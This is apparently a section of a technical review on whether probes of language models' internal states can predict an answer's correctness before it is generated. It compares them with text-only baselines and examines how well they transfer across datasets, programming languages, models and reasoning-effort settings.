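Bulut used real data to measure how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a model will answer it correctly. He scored each of 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by the success rate of the model's other answers to the same problem. The score uses neither the wording of the problem nor the answer being scored, and for 92% of the problems it depends on only one other answer. Its AUROC was 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on 16,384 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to graduate-level science questions.

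Published probes that use hidden states recorded while the model is reasoning have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. They could have achieved AUROCs close to these by identifying which problem the model was working on.

This score is impractical as a predictor because it needs graded answers to the same question. It is also slightly biased against right answers. If three of four answers are right, each right answer has two right answers among the other three, while the wrong answer has three. The score therefore always ranks wrong answers above right answers to the same question, and it succeeds only when comparing answers to different questions.

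Bulut then tested a probe directly, using a public collection in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had answered each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. He trained the probe on hidden states from each answer's first four tokens. The model had started sampling by then, so two attempts at the same problem could have different states, and a same-question AUROC above 0.5 was possible. With eight answers per problem, the AUROC averaged over all pairs was 0.849, close to the 0.84 that Joey David reported for a similar probe in 2025.

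Among answers to the same problem, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is no better than chance. This test used all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems that had a reasonable mix of right and wrong answers. A null result after only four tokens is not surprising, because answers to one problem may often open with similar words. But the probe also stayed at chance at nine later points, up to token 512.

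The two results are compatible because $w$ is tiny in this data. The model got about 93% of its answers right, so each failure in the eight-answer sample was paired with roughly 950 successes, at most seven of them from the same problem. Even ordering the attempts perfectly within every problem would have changed the overall AUROC by less than 0.005.

The overall AUROC also fell quickly as the answer went on, to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onward. Bulut's explanation is that the first few hidden states still contain a lot of information about the problem, which fades as the model writes. If so, the end of the prompt is a good place to measure difficulty. Much better prediction was possible, since the success rate of a problem's other 255 answers had an AUROC of 0.981 on the same sample.

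In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Bulut trained separate probes for each of the 22 problems and found some information about individual attempts. Three problems had a strong signal at the fourth token, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92, but they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. For two of these problems, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had skipped its reasoning.

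The study has several stated limits:

- The test within problems covers one 7-billion-parameter model and only mathematics.
- Bulut recomputed the hidden states with a compressed version of the model, whose most likely next token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time.
- He does not know the sampling temperature behind the public answers.
- He does not claim that the result holds for larger models, other subjects, or points in the reasoning where the model has just written a tentative answer.

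He also ran a pre-registered experiment on two small models. Adding 15 signals from the first 512 tokens to a difficulty baseline raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 33 test runs, the 95% interval for the gain was −0.054 to 0.167, so this experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that a probe can detect more than the difficulty of the question. It studied models that pass text repeatedly through the same layers. Early in the reasoning, the probe distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.740. The test had only 73 pairs of answers, but even the lower end of the 95% interval (0.636 to 0.831) is well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

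### What self-knowledge could mean before an answer exists

A same-question AUROC of 0.5 does not show that a model lacks self-knowledge. A model with a perfect internal estimate of its chance of success would also score 0.5, because that estimate is the same for every attempt at the question. The differences in outcome between attempts are due to chance, and a model should not be expected to predict them in advance.

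It is still unclear whether a probe tells questions apart by what the model knows or only by how hard they are. One of Kazei's obscure items asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The wording suggests that a small model could easily get this wrong, but it doesn't show whether a particular model learned the name Rod Steiger in training. If the hidden state does show that, a probe reading it should predict correctness better than a predictor that has only the text.

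The value of comparing the classifier with a text-only predictor depends on how good that predictor is. The model computes its hidden state from the prompt, so a text predictor with enough graded answers could in principle learn the same pattern from the text alone. The classifier therefore provides only weak evidence of self-knowledge if it beats a word count, and much stronger evidence if it beats a large embedding model trained on the same labels.

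### How much a predictor can learn from the question alone

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict which factual questions Llama 3 8B would get right. The encoder is too small to store many facts, so its predictions can draw on little beyond the subject and form of the question. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

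Several shortcuts could let the classifier predict success without detecting self-knowledge. A question with two possible answers is easier to guess than an open one, and a model may be better at science than at history. The classifier could also exploit incomplete answer keys. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will reject other correct answers, and the classifier can learn that answers to this type of question tend to be marked wrong.

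Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's to estimate how much of the probe's performance comes from the model's own state. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the probe scored 0.888 and the encoder 0.826, a difference of 0.06. When they put different subjects in the training and test sets, both scores fell, to 0.703 and 0.576, and the difference grew to 0.13. On Explain, which asks for longer answers, the same change shrank the difference from 0.15 to 0.07. The subtraction assumes that the contributions of the question and the model's state add together. Anything the small encoder misses also counts as self-knowledge, including clues that a better text model would find.

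Kazei's text baselines were stricter because one included the question writer's difficulty label. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B. "Majority" means always predicting the more common outcome. Kazei calls a question recent if its answer postdates the model's training data.

| Prediction | Majority | Best text predictor | Probe | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
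| Correct answer, recent questions removed | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
| Correct answer, obscure questions only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |
| Refusal rather than wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 points |

With recent questions removed, the probe beats the majority guess by 32 points, but the text predictor alone beats it by 29. Comparing the probe only with the majority guess would therefore overstate what the hidden state contributes. The probe's gains over the text predictor in predicting correctness are also no larger than the variation (3 to 6 points) between the five parts of the data on which Kazei tested the probes, so the hidden state may have added nothing for this model.

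*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found a similar problem when models had to write the conclusion that followed from a set of logical premises. In transfer tests, a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe that used hidden states from before the answer. The paper gives the ranking without the scores, so the size of the lead is unclear. Correct answers were also rare, at 5.5% under the strictest grading, which probably favours the four-input baseline over a probe with a thousand or more inputs.

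The labels were also a problem. When Villuri and colleagues graded answers by keyword overlap, 15.7% counted as correct, nearly three times the share under two language-model judges. Overlap partly reflects an answer's length and style, so a probe can predict these labels by detecting style. This kind of false signal persisted even in transfer tests.

### Positive results that survive the controls

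The question's text does not explain every result. The largest exception among the small models is Kazei's probe for Llama 3.2 3B, which beat the best text predictor by 21 to 25 points on two trivia sets. On mathematics, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes predicted a model's own failures better than either word frequencies or human difficulty ratings did. In Di Cicco's code experiment, the probe's AUROC was still 0.842 after he removed the linear effect of prompt length.

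Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested self-knowledge more directly in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden state after the question or another language model's. If a model's hidden state contains information about its own knowledge that the other model's state lacks, the probe on the model's own state should do better.

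On complete test sets, it usually didn't. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one model knows a fact is also a fairly good sign that another does. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

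The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the model's own state minus that of the best probe on another model's state, averaged over layers.

| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, different outcomes | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, different outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
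| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |

When the outcomes differ, each model's own state predicts its success slightly better than another model's state does on both factual datasets, and all six gains are statistically significant. The advantage is absent in the early layers and grows with depth, as expected if it comes from the model retrieving a fact. On MATH, the differences are slightly negative, between −0.004 and −0.011. Whether a model can solve a mathematics problem seems to depend more on the problem, which other models can also represent, than on whether the model has memorised a fact.

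Selecting questions with different outcomes does put the other model's probe at a disadvantage. In training, that probe could partly rely on signs that the other model would succeed, because the two models usually succeeded together. On the selected questions, those signs always point to the wrong prediction. The disadvantage arises only if hidden states contain information specific to each model, so the result is still evidence that such information exists. But the size of the advantage for a model's own probe is a poor guide to its practical value, since a deployed predictor has to handle all the questions.

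Predictions of refusal are easier to tie to the model itself than predictions of correctness. The refusal probe beat the text predictors by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, an even larger lead than on Qwen3-1.7B. As Kazei points out, refusing is something the model does, so its hidden state must at some point determine whether it refuses. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, and the model doesn't need to represent it.

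Kazei also tested whether these directions affect the output, by adding them to Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state just before the first token. A push towards refusal made 97% of 30 previously wrong answers open with refusal wording, though only 30% ended as refusals. A strong push the other way made the model attempt questions that it had refused, and 77% of its responses were wrong, so it had not been refusing many questions that it could answer. Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect, so even where a probe can predict correctness, the model may not use that information to generate its answer.

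Some information in the hidden state is about the problem rather than the model. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 candidate conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from the premises. The model answered yes every time. A probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, well above the 0.759 for a measure of word overlap and the 0.642 for a separate text encoder. But because the model always answers yes, it is correct exactly when the conclusion is valid, so predicting its success is the same task as judging validity. The result shows that the model had computed much of what determines validity, but doesn't show that it represents its own reliability.

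Most of this information was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

### The test to ask for

A study that claims hidden states provide extra information should measure how much they improve a good text predictor:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{text} + \text{hidden state}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{text})$$

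Both predictors should use the same training and test questions, with all attempts at a question and any near-duplicates on the same side of the split. The text predictor should include all the features an outsider could easily get, such as length, word frequencies, a modern embedding, the subject, the format and any difficulty label. It should be tuned as much as the probe. The confidence interval should come from resampling questions rather than individual attempts.

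In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measure how much a probe on the model's hidden state improves error prediction, although the model has already written the answers. They train a separate classifier on each of the other sources of information, such as the prompt, the answer text and the token probabilities, and another classifier combines their scores. They compare results with and without the probe's score, keeping everything else the same.

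On a task that required recalling identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.944 alone. The other sources together reached 0.989 without it, and adding the probe raised this by only 0.0016. On multiple-choice questions, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of only 0.792 alone, but adding it to the other sources raised their AUROC from 0.747 to 0.806. The weaker probe was much more useful because the other sources left more room for improvement.

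The strength of the baseline matters just as much. For the same Llama questions, the first baseline included only the text of the option the model chose. When Li and colleagues added the model's full response, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The final predictor, which included hidden states, was about equally good in both cases, so the first gain was larger because the baseline left out readily available information.

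Comparing two predictors' separate scores shows which is better alone, not how much combining them would help. In the looped-model study, hidden states alone scored 0.683, and a baseline of token probabilities and question features scored 0.681. Despite these similar scores, adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, although the gain counts as unresolved under the study's rules, which were fixed in advance. Many comparisons between pre-generation probes and text baselines report only separate scores.

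In the same study, the researcher gave one classifier 24,576 hidden-state numbers and a handful of question features. The classifier put almost no weight on the question features and scored the same as one using the hidden states alone. Compressing the hidden states first, or combining separate scores as Li and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### What matters for use and what matters for introspection

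An operator who wants to send hard questions to a stronger model needs to know which questions are hard for the current one. The predictor can use either the model's self-knowledge or the wording of the question, as long as it keeps working on new questions. A text predictor that does as well as a probe can also be used with a closed model, but an operator who already hosts the model may find even a small gain from a probe worthwhile.

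Another model's hidden states often predict a model's success just as well as its own do. This weakens claims of self-knowledge, but it also suggests an operator could predict a closed model's success from the hidden states of a small open one, given graded answers from the closed model.

The result on same-question pairs means that a predictor that uses only the prompt can't choose the best of five sampled answers. Such a predictor also gives a second attempt the same chance of success as the first, even though a failure is often a sign that the question is harder than it looked. Before spending money on a better predictor, an operator can estimate the randomness ceiling by sampling some questions repeatedly, which shows how much of the remaining error is due to chance. Relying on a question's subject or format is a problem mainly when the mix of questions changes.

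The important comparison for introspection is between a model and an equally well-informed outsider. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made this comparison by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict, in words, their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no evidence that either had private access to facts about itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for frontier models, using a benchmark designed to separate self-modelling from outside inference, though the ability did not transfer easily between tasks. Both studies test what models can report about themselves. A probe could find information that a model can't put into words, so neither study settles what a hidden state contains before the model answers.

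## Transfer to new subjects, benchmarks and models

Most of the predictors described so far were tested on the same kind of questions they were trained on. In practice, users of a medical assistant may start asking about drug prices, a team may move from Python to Java, or a provider may replace the model. Researchers test whether a predictor still works after such a distribution shift by fitting it on one dataset and scoring it on another without refitting.

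### A trivia direction on five other datasets

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind, using hidden states from before generation. They took six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, fitted a difference-of-means direction on the remaining trivia, and scored that direction on five other datasets:

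- which country a city is in (10,000 questions)
- the birth years of notable people (16,000)
- which country won a given Olympic event (9,000)
- sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" (6,000)
- GSM8K word problems (8,000)

All the questions are open-ended, so lucky guesses are rare. The team compared the direction with an assessor (a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings of the same trivia questions) and with the percentage confidence that each model stated when asked. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models.

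| Test set | Llama 3.3 70B: hidden state | Embedding | Stated confidence | Qwen 2.5 7B: hidden state | Embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.643 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.800 | 0.723 | 0.637 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.758 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.586 | 0.622 | 0.531 |
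| Arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.400 | 0.517 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.513 |

On trivia, the assessor outperformed the hidden state for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. On the other three factual datasets, the hidden state outperformed the assessor in 17 of 18 comparisons, with Qwen 2.5 7B on medals the only exception. Its lead was largest on cities, at 0.07 to 0.22. On medals, four of its five leads were less than 0.06.

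Nothing worked on GSM8K. Across the six models and three methods, every AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.601.

### Whether embeddings lack the signal

The team concludes that the hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's own competence that the meaning of the question alone does not provide. This direction did transfer better than these assessors, but the reason is less certain, partly because the two predictors used different classifiers as well as different inputs.

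Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression adjusts 3,072 weights to fit the trivia labels. Fitting the labels more closely can hurt transfer, as it did when boosted trees replaced logistic regression on the same embeddings.

The direction may also measure how familiar the names in a question are. Models are more accurate about famous people and large cities, and an embedding built to compare meanings can do so with little information about fame. Mistral 7B's highest- and lowest-scoring answers about birth years fit this explanation. Its highest-scoring right answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its lowest-scoring ones were about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

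Familiarity could also explain the results on sums, where long numbers are both rarer and harder, and the failure on GSM8K, whose problems are mostly about everyday things. A baseline using city populations or the number of visits to a person's Wikipedia page would test this conjecture. If it is right, the direction detects something about what the model knows, but much of what it detects would be common to all language models. That would fit Ashuach and colleagues' earlier finding that another model's hidden states often predict a model's success about as well as its own.

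Hidden states also did better on short factual questions in Seo and colleagues' tests on new subjects, but not on questions with longer answers. An operator who expects the subject to change therefore has a reasonable case for using a probe on short factual questions.

### Sums transfer, word problems do not

The trivia direction predicted success on plain sums for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86. Of everything Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, it failed only on the word problems in GSM8K. They describe this failure as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness, but that doesn't fit the results on plain sums.

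The examples in the GSM8K prompt gave only a final number, so the models answered the word problems without writing out any steps and solved 11% to 44% of them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved 9% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 85% when it reasoned first, and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 20% and 90%. The failed transfer therefore concerns which word problems a model can solve without writing out steps, which is not how people normally use these models for mathematics.

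The hidden states do contain some information about success on GSM8K. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of the questions correctly, while the trivia direction managed 50%. (The test sets appear to have been balanced, so guessing would also get 50%.)

Probes can also transfer between sets of mathematics problems. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. These probes read the model's state during reasoning, when part of the solution already exists, so the result is only indirect evidence about prediction from the prompt.

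### Rankings that transfer with thresholds that fail

An operator usually needs a cut-off as well as a ranking, and the cut-off transfers much less reliably. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but with the cut-off fixed on trivia its accuracy was 50.0%, no better than guessing. A direction and cut-off trained on cities reached 77.4%. For Llama 3.3 70B on sums, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.835, but its accuracy was 52.0% with the trivia cut-off, compared with 94.3% for a direction and cut-off trained on sums.

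A simple shift would produce this pattern. Suppose that a new type of question, or the instructions that come with it, adds the same vector $c$ to every hidden state. The score of every question along the direction $w$ then changes by the same amount:

$$\text{score}(h + c) = \text{score}(h) + \frac{c \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The questions stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But every question may now fall on the same side of the old cut-off. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model similarly ranked arithmetic questions well but gave poor probabilities for them.

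The shift is also a problem for a system that handles several subjects at once. If city questions all gain two points and trivia questions gain none, an easy trivia question can rank below a hard city question. An AUROC computed separately for each dataset can't detect this. The operator can estimate the shift and correct for it by grading a sample of questions from each subject.

Kazei used accuracy to test transfer between three factual datasets. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat a baseline of always predicting the more common outcome by 18.9 points on its own dataset and by 15.2 points on the others. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse on average than this baseline. Kazei takes this as a sign that the Gemma probe had learned content specific to each dataset. But accuracy depends on both the ranking and the cut-off, so shifted cut-offs could also explain the result,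 in which case the probes may have kept some of their ranking ability.

### "I don't know" and other behaviours

Some of the models in the TriviaQA study occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt required an answer. The questions that led to these replies scored lower on the trivia direction than the questions the models attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures confidence.

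This result comes partly from the labels, because the team counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Any such replies in the trivia data therefore helped determine the direction. Refitting the direction without those replies would show whether it still separates abstentions from failed attempts.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, predicted abstention directly, along with several other behaviours. They trained linear probes on the state at the last prompt token, before generation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe made a prediction only when its confidence exceeded a cut-off, which they chose so that at least 90% of such predictions were right on a validation set. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods for controlling error rates.

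For 83% of the requests in a set of harmful and harmless ones, the probes were confident about whether the model would refuse. On two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, they were confident in 44% and 15% of cases. On each of the three sets, more than 90% of the confident predictions were right. Other probes predicted whether the model would break a required output format or give an answer to which it assigned low probability. The probes for low-probability answers were confident in only about 4% of cases.

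On 27 classification datasets, Ashok and May also used a probe to predict which answer the model would give after writing an explanation. Skipping the explanation whenever the probe's confidence was high reduced the computation used for generation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points.

But when they predicted whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, accuracy was close to chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if recognising it takes knowledge that the model lacks. This fits Kazei's argument that refusals depend only on the model, while correctness also depends on the world. However, PredictaBoard's best assessors reached AUROCs near 0.7 on multiple-choice exams using only the question's text, so near-chance accuracy isn't a general limit. Lucky guesses also make multiple-choice outcomes harder to predict.

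The 90% target holds only if new questions resemble the validation questions. When Ashok and May tested probes on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets left out of training, the saving rose to 81% and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. The probes seem to have been confident too often on unfamiliar data, although this compares averages over different groups of datasets.

### What nearly orthogonal directions mean

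Another way to study transfer is to compare the directions themselves. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate direction on each dataset. The directions from narrow datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another, except those for cities and birth years, which were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. The narrow directions transferred only in some cases, while the TriviaQA direction transferred best overall. They infer that some of the narrow directions capture features of their dataset that happen to correlate with success. A direction trained on medals, for instance, might partly represent the sport or the decade. TriviaQA is more varied, so it offers fewer such cues.

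In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across skills. They gave five models questions with candidate answers attached and took the average difference between the models' internal states for right and wrong answers as a "correctness direction". Across science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, no two directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in geometrically independent ways. This is only supporting evidence for pre-generation prediction, because the states were read after an answer was present.

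Low cosines are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Suppose one dataset gives the direction (1, 3, 0) and another gives (1, 0, 3). The first component tracks correctness in both datasets, and the others track features specific to each dataset. The cosine is only 0.1. But if the feature tracked by the second component hardly varies in the second dataset, the first direction will rank that dataset's questions almost entirely by correctness and so transfer well.

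Something like this seems to have happened in Armstrong and colleagues' data. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet using the science direction to choose answers to the biology questions raised accuracy by 20.4 points over choosing the answer with the highest probability. The direction trained on biology gave no gain, probably because the biology benchmark had so few training examples. The low similarity may simply reflect a poor estimate of the biology direction.

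Their transfer results are more convincing. The same science direction added only 4.8 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 41.5 for a direction trained on TruthfulQA. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points in three models.

Two other studies that probed a model's internal state after it answered also found uneven transfer. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Probes refitted to HaluEval reached 0.99. Training on several datasets together raised scores on science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 points for three of the models. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a probe of the model's later check on its answer had an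 AUROC of 0.934 when trained on a sentence-comparison task and tested on trivia, but only 0.587 in the other direction, so trivia is not always the better training set.

### Code in another language or from another benchmark

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) trained probes on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. It used versions of the same contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, and kept every version of a problem on the same side of the split, so language was the only planned difference between training and test.

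Most of the predictors read the hidden state after the model has written a program, but one probe reads it at the end of the prompt. The table compares this probe with one that reads the hidden state at the last token of the code.

| Model | When the state is read | Same language | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Before generation | 0.891 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | After the code | 0.895 | 0.795 |
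| GPT-OSS-20B | Before generation | 0.720 | 0.669 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | After the code | 0.864 | 0.673 |

When the training and test languages are the same, the probe that reads Qwen3-Coder's state before generation does as well as the one that reads the finished code. Its AUROC is also close to the 0.881 that Di Cicco reported. When the languages differ, its AUROC falls by 0.14, but it still ranks problems usefully.

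Part of the loss may come from differences between the languages. In one test set, 42% of Qwen3-Coder's Python programs passed, compared with 24% of its C++ programs, so a problem the model can solve in Python may be too hard for it in C++.

Campos and colleagues tested transfer between benchmarks only after the model had written its code. Unlike LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench consists of practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.844 for a probe trained on LiveCodeBench itself. They also asked the model whether the program was correct and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the prediction, which scored 0.815 without any training. When the benchmarks differ enough, a trained probe can therefore do worse than simply asking the model, although this question requires a finished program.

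*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) also studied probes that read the model's state during generation. These probes transferred between coding tasks to some extent, but they still performed worse on tasks closer to real software projects.

### Moving to a new model

A probe works only with the model that produced its training data. Hidden states differ in size between models, with 3,584 numbers in Qwen 2.5 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Matching sizes wouldn't be enough, because the position of a number has no fixed meaning. If an engineer swapped the 7th and 12th numbers throughout a model, along with all the weights that use them, the model would write the same text, but its old probe would multiply those two numbers by the wrong weights. Separately trained models differ in far more complicated ways than this swap.

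An updated version of a model may represent information internally in much the same way as the old version, so a probe trained on the old version could still be useful. But the update may change which questions the model gets right, so the operator needs to test the probe again.

With an assessor, only the record of right and wrong answers has to be replaced. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, reduced the number of new answers required by reusing the results of earlier models. Their method has four steps:

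1. Collect earlier models' graded answers to a large set of questions.
2. Choose about 100 of these as reference questions.
3. Train one classifier on every pair of an earlier model and a question. Its input combines features of the question with the model's 100 results on the reference questions, each coded as 0 or 1.
4. Run the new model on the reference questions and give its results to the classifier, which can then predict the new model's success on other questions.

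The question's features often include the similarity of its embedding to that of each reference question. If a new question closely resembles reference question 37, the classifier can use the new model's result on question 37 to make its prediction. The effect of each result then has to depend on the similarity, which a plain linear model can't represent. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore used boosted trees, or gave a linear model the products of each similarity and result as extra inputs.

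The method was tested on two collections of results, one from 30 models on 4,285 questions and the other from 14 OpenAI models on 37,529 reasoning questions. In the second collection, the classifier was trained on results from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models to predict which questions GPT-4 models would answer correctly.

When the new questions were of the same kind as the training questions, the method was only slightly worse than an assessor trained on the new model's own graded answers, about 26,000 of them in the larger collection. It was usually at least as good as an assessor that ignored the new model's results, or one trained only on those 100 results. Randomly chosen reference questions worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

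When the test questions required a different kind of reasoning, every method got worse, including the assessors trained for each new model. In four of these seven tests, one or both of the simpler assessors beat the new method. OpenAI embeddings, which had been the best features for familiar questions, often did worse than simple averages of word vectors.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on new kinds of question. But the choice of features is probably part of the problem, because in the TriviaQA study hidden states predicted success on several factual datasets where embeddings did much worse.

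A later study, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, raises a further doubt about small reference sets. It compared 11 methods for estimating a new model's overall benchmark score from a few questions, on 19 benchmarks. All the methods relied on the new model being similar to earlier ones, and they became much less accurate when it was stronger than any they had learned from.

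The study did not test predictions for individual questions, but the same weakness could matter there because operators often replace a model with a stronger one. Pacchiardi and colleagues' success with GPT-4 doesn't rule this out. They measured AUROC, which depends only on how a predictor ranks questions, so a predictor can score well even if it underestimates a stronger model's chances on every question.

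## Why extended reasoning makes success harder to predict

Raising a model's reasoning effort changes which questions it can solve, so a predictor trained at the old setting needs new labels, much as it would for a new model. Even with new labels, it may be less accurate than before. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort, and found that the probes became less accurate as effort rose, even though the model solved more questions.

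| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote accuracy on MATH | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Linear probe: average AUROC on three mathematics benchmarks | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe: correlation with success rates on AMC problems | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from a model's hidden states, but the results for each benchmark in their appendix support a narrower conclusion.

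### Thirty problems cause most of the fall in AUROC

The first three benchmarks in this table make up the average. The last column is an estimate from the model's accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Low | Medium | High | Failures at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 400 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 74 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 2 |
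| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 485 |
| LiveCodeBench | 341 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 72 |

AIME 2025 has a third of the weight in the average but accounts for about four-fifths of its fall. Without it, the average is 0.81 at low reasoning effort, 0.75 at medium and 0.77 at high. The AIME score at high effort depends on where the probe ranks two failures. Another table in the same appendix lists that score as 0.286 instead of 0.375.

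The AIME probe also had few failures to learn from at high effort. The model solved about 96% of older AIME problems at that setting, which would leave roughly 22 failures among the 598 training problems. A probe trained on MATH did better on AIME 2025 at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.68. Across all three benchmarks, the MATH-trained probes averaged 0.72 at low effort, 0.69 at medium and 0.74 at high, so their performance shows no overall fall from low to high effort.

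The best evidence of a real decline comes from AMC, which is not part of the average. AUROC on AMC fell by 0.10, about six times the standard error by a common approximation. A shortage of failures could also explain part of this drop, because the AMC probes had only 640 training problems and higher effort cut the failures among them from roughly 250 to 100. On GSM8K, AUROC fell only between low and medium effort, and on MATH and LiveCodeBench it did not clearly change.

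### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

The AMC problems are useful because both students and models have attempted them. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, uses such results to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that test-taker $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$$

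Here $\theta_j$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) fitted this formula to 32 language models' results on programming problems, treating the models as test-takers. They estimated an ability of −0.99 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length, and −3.28 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't. On a problem of difficulty −1, the formula gives the first model a 50% chance of success and the second a 9% chance.

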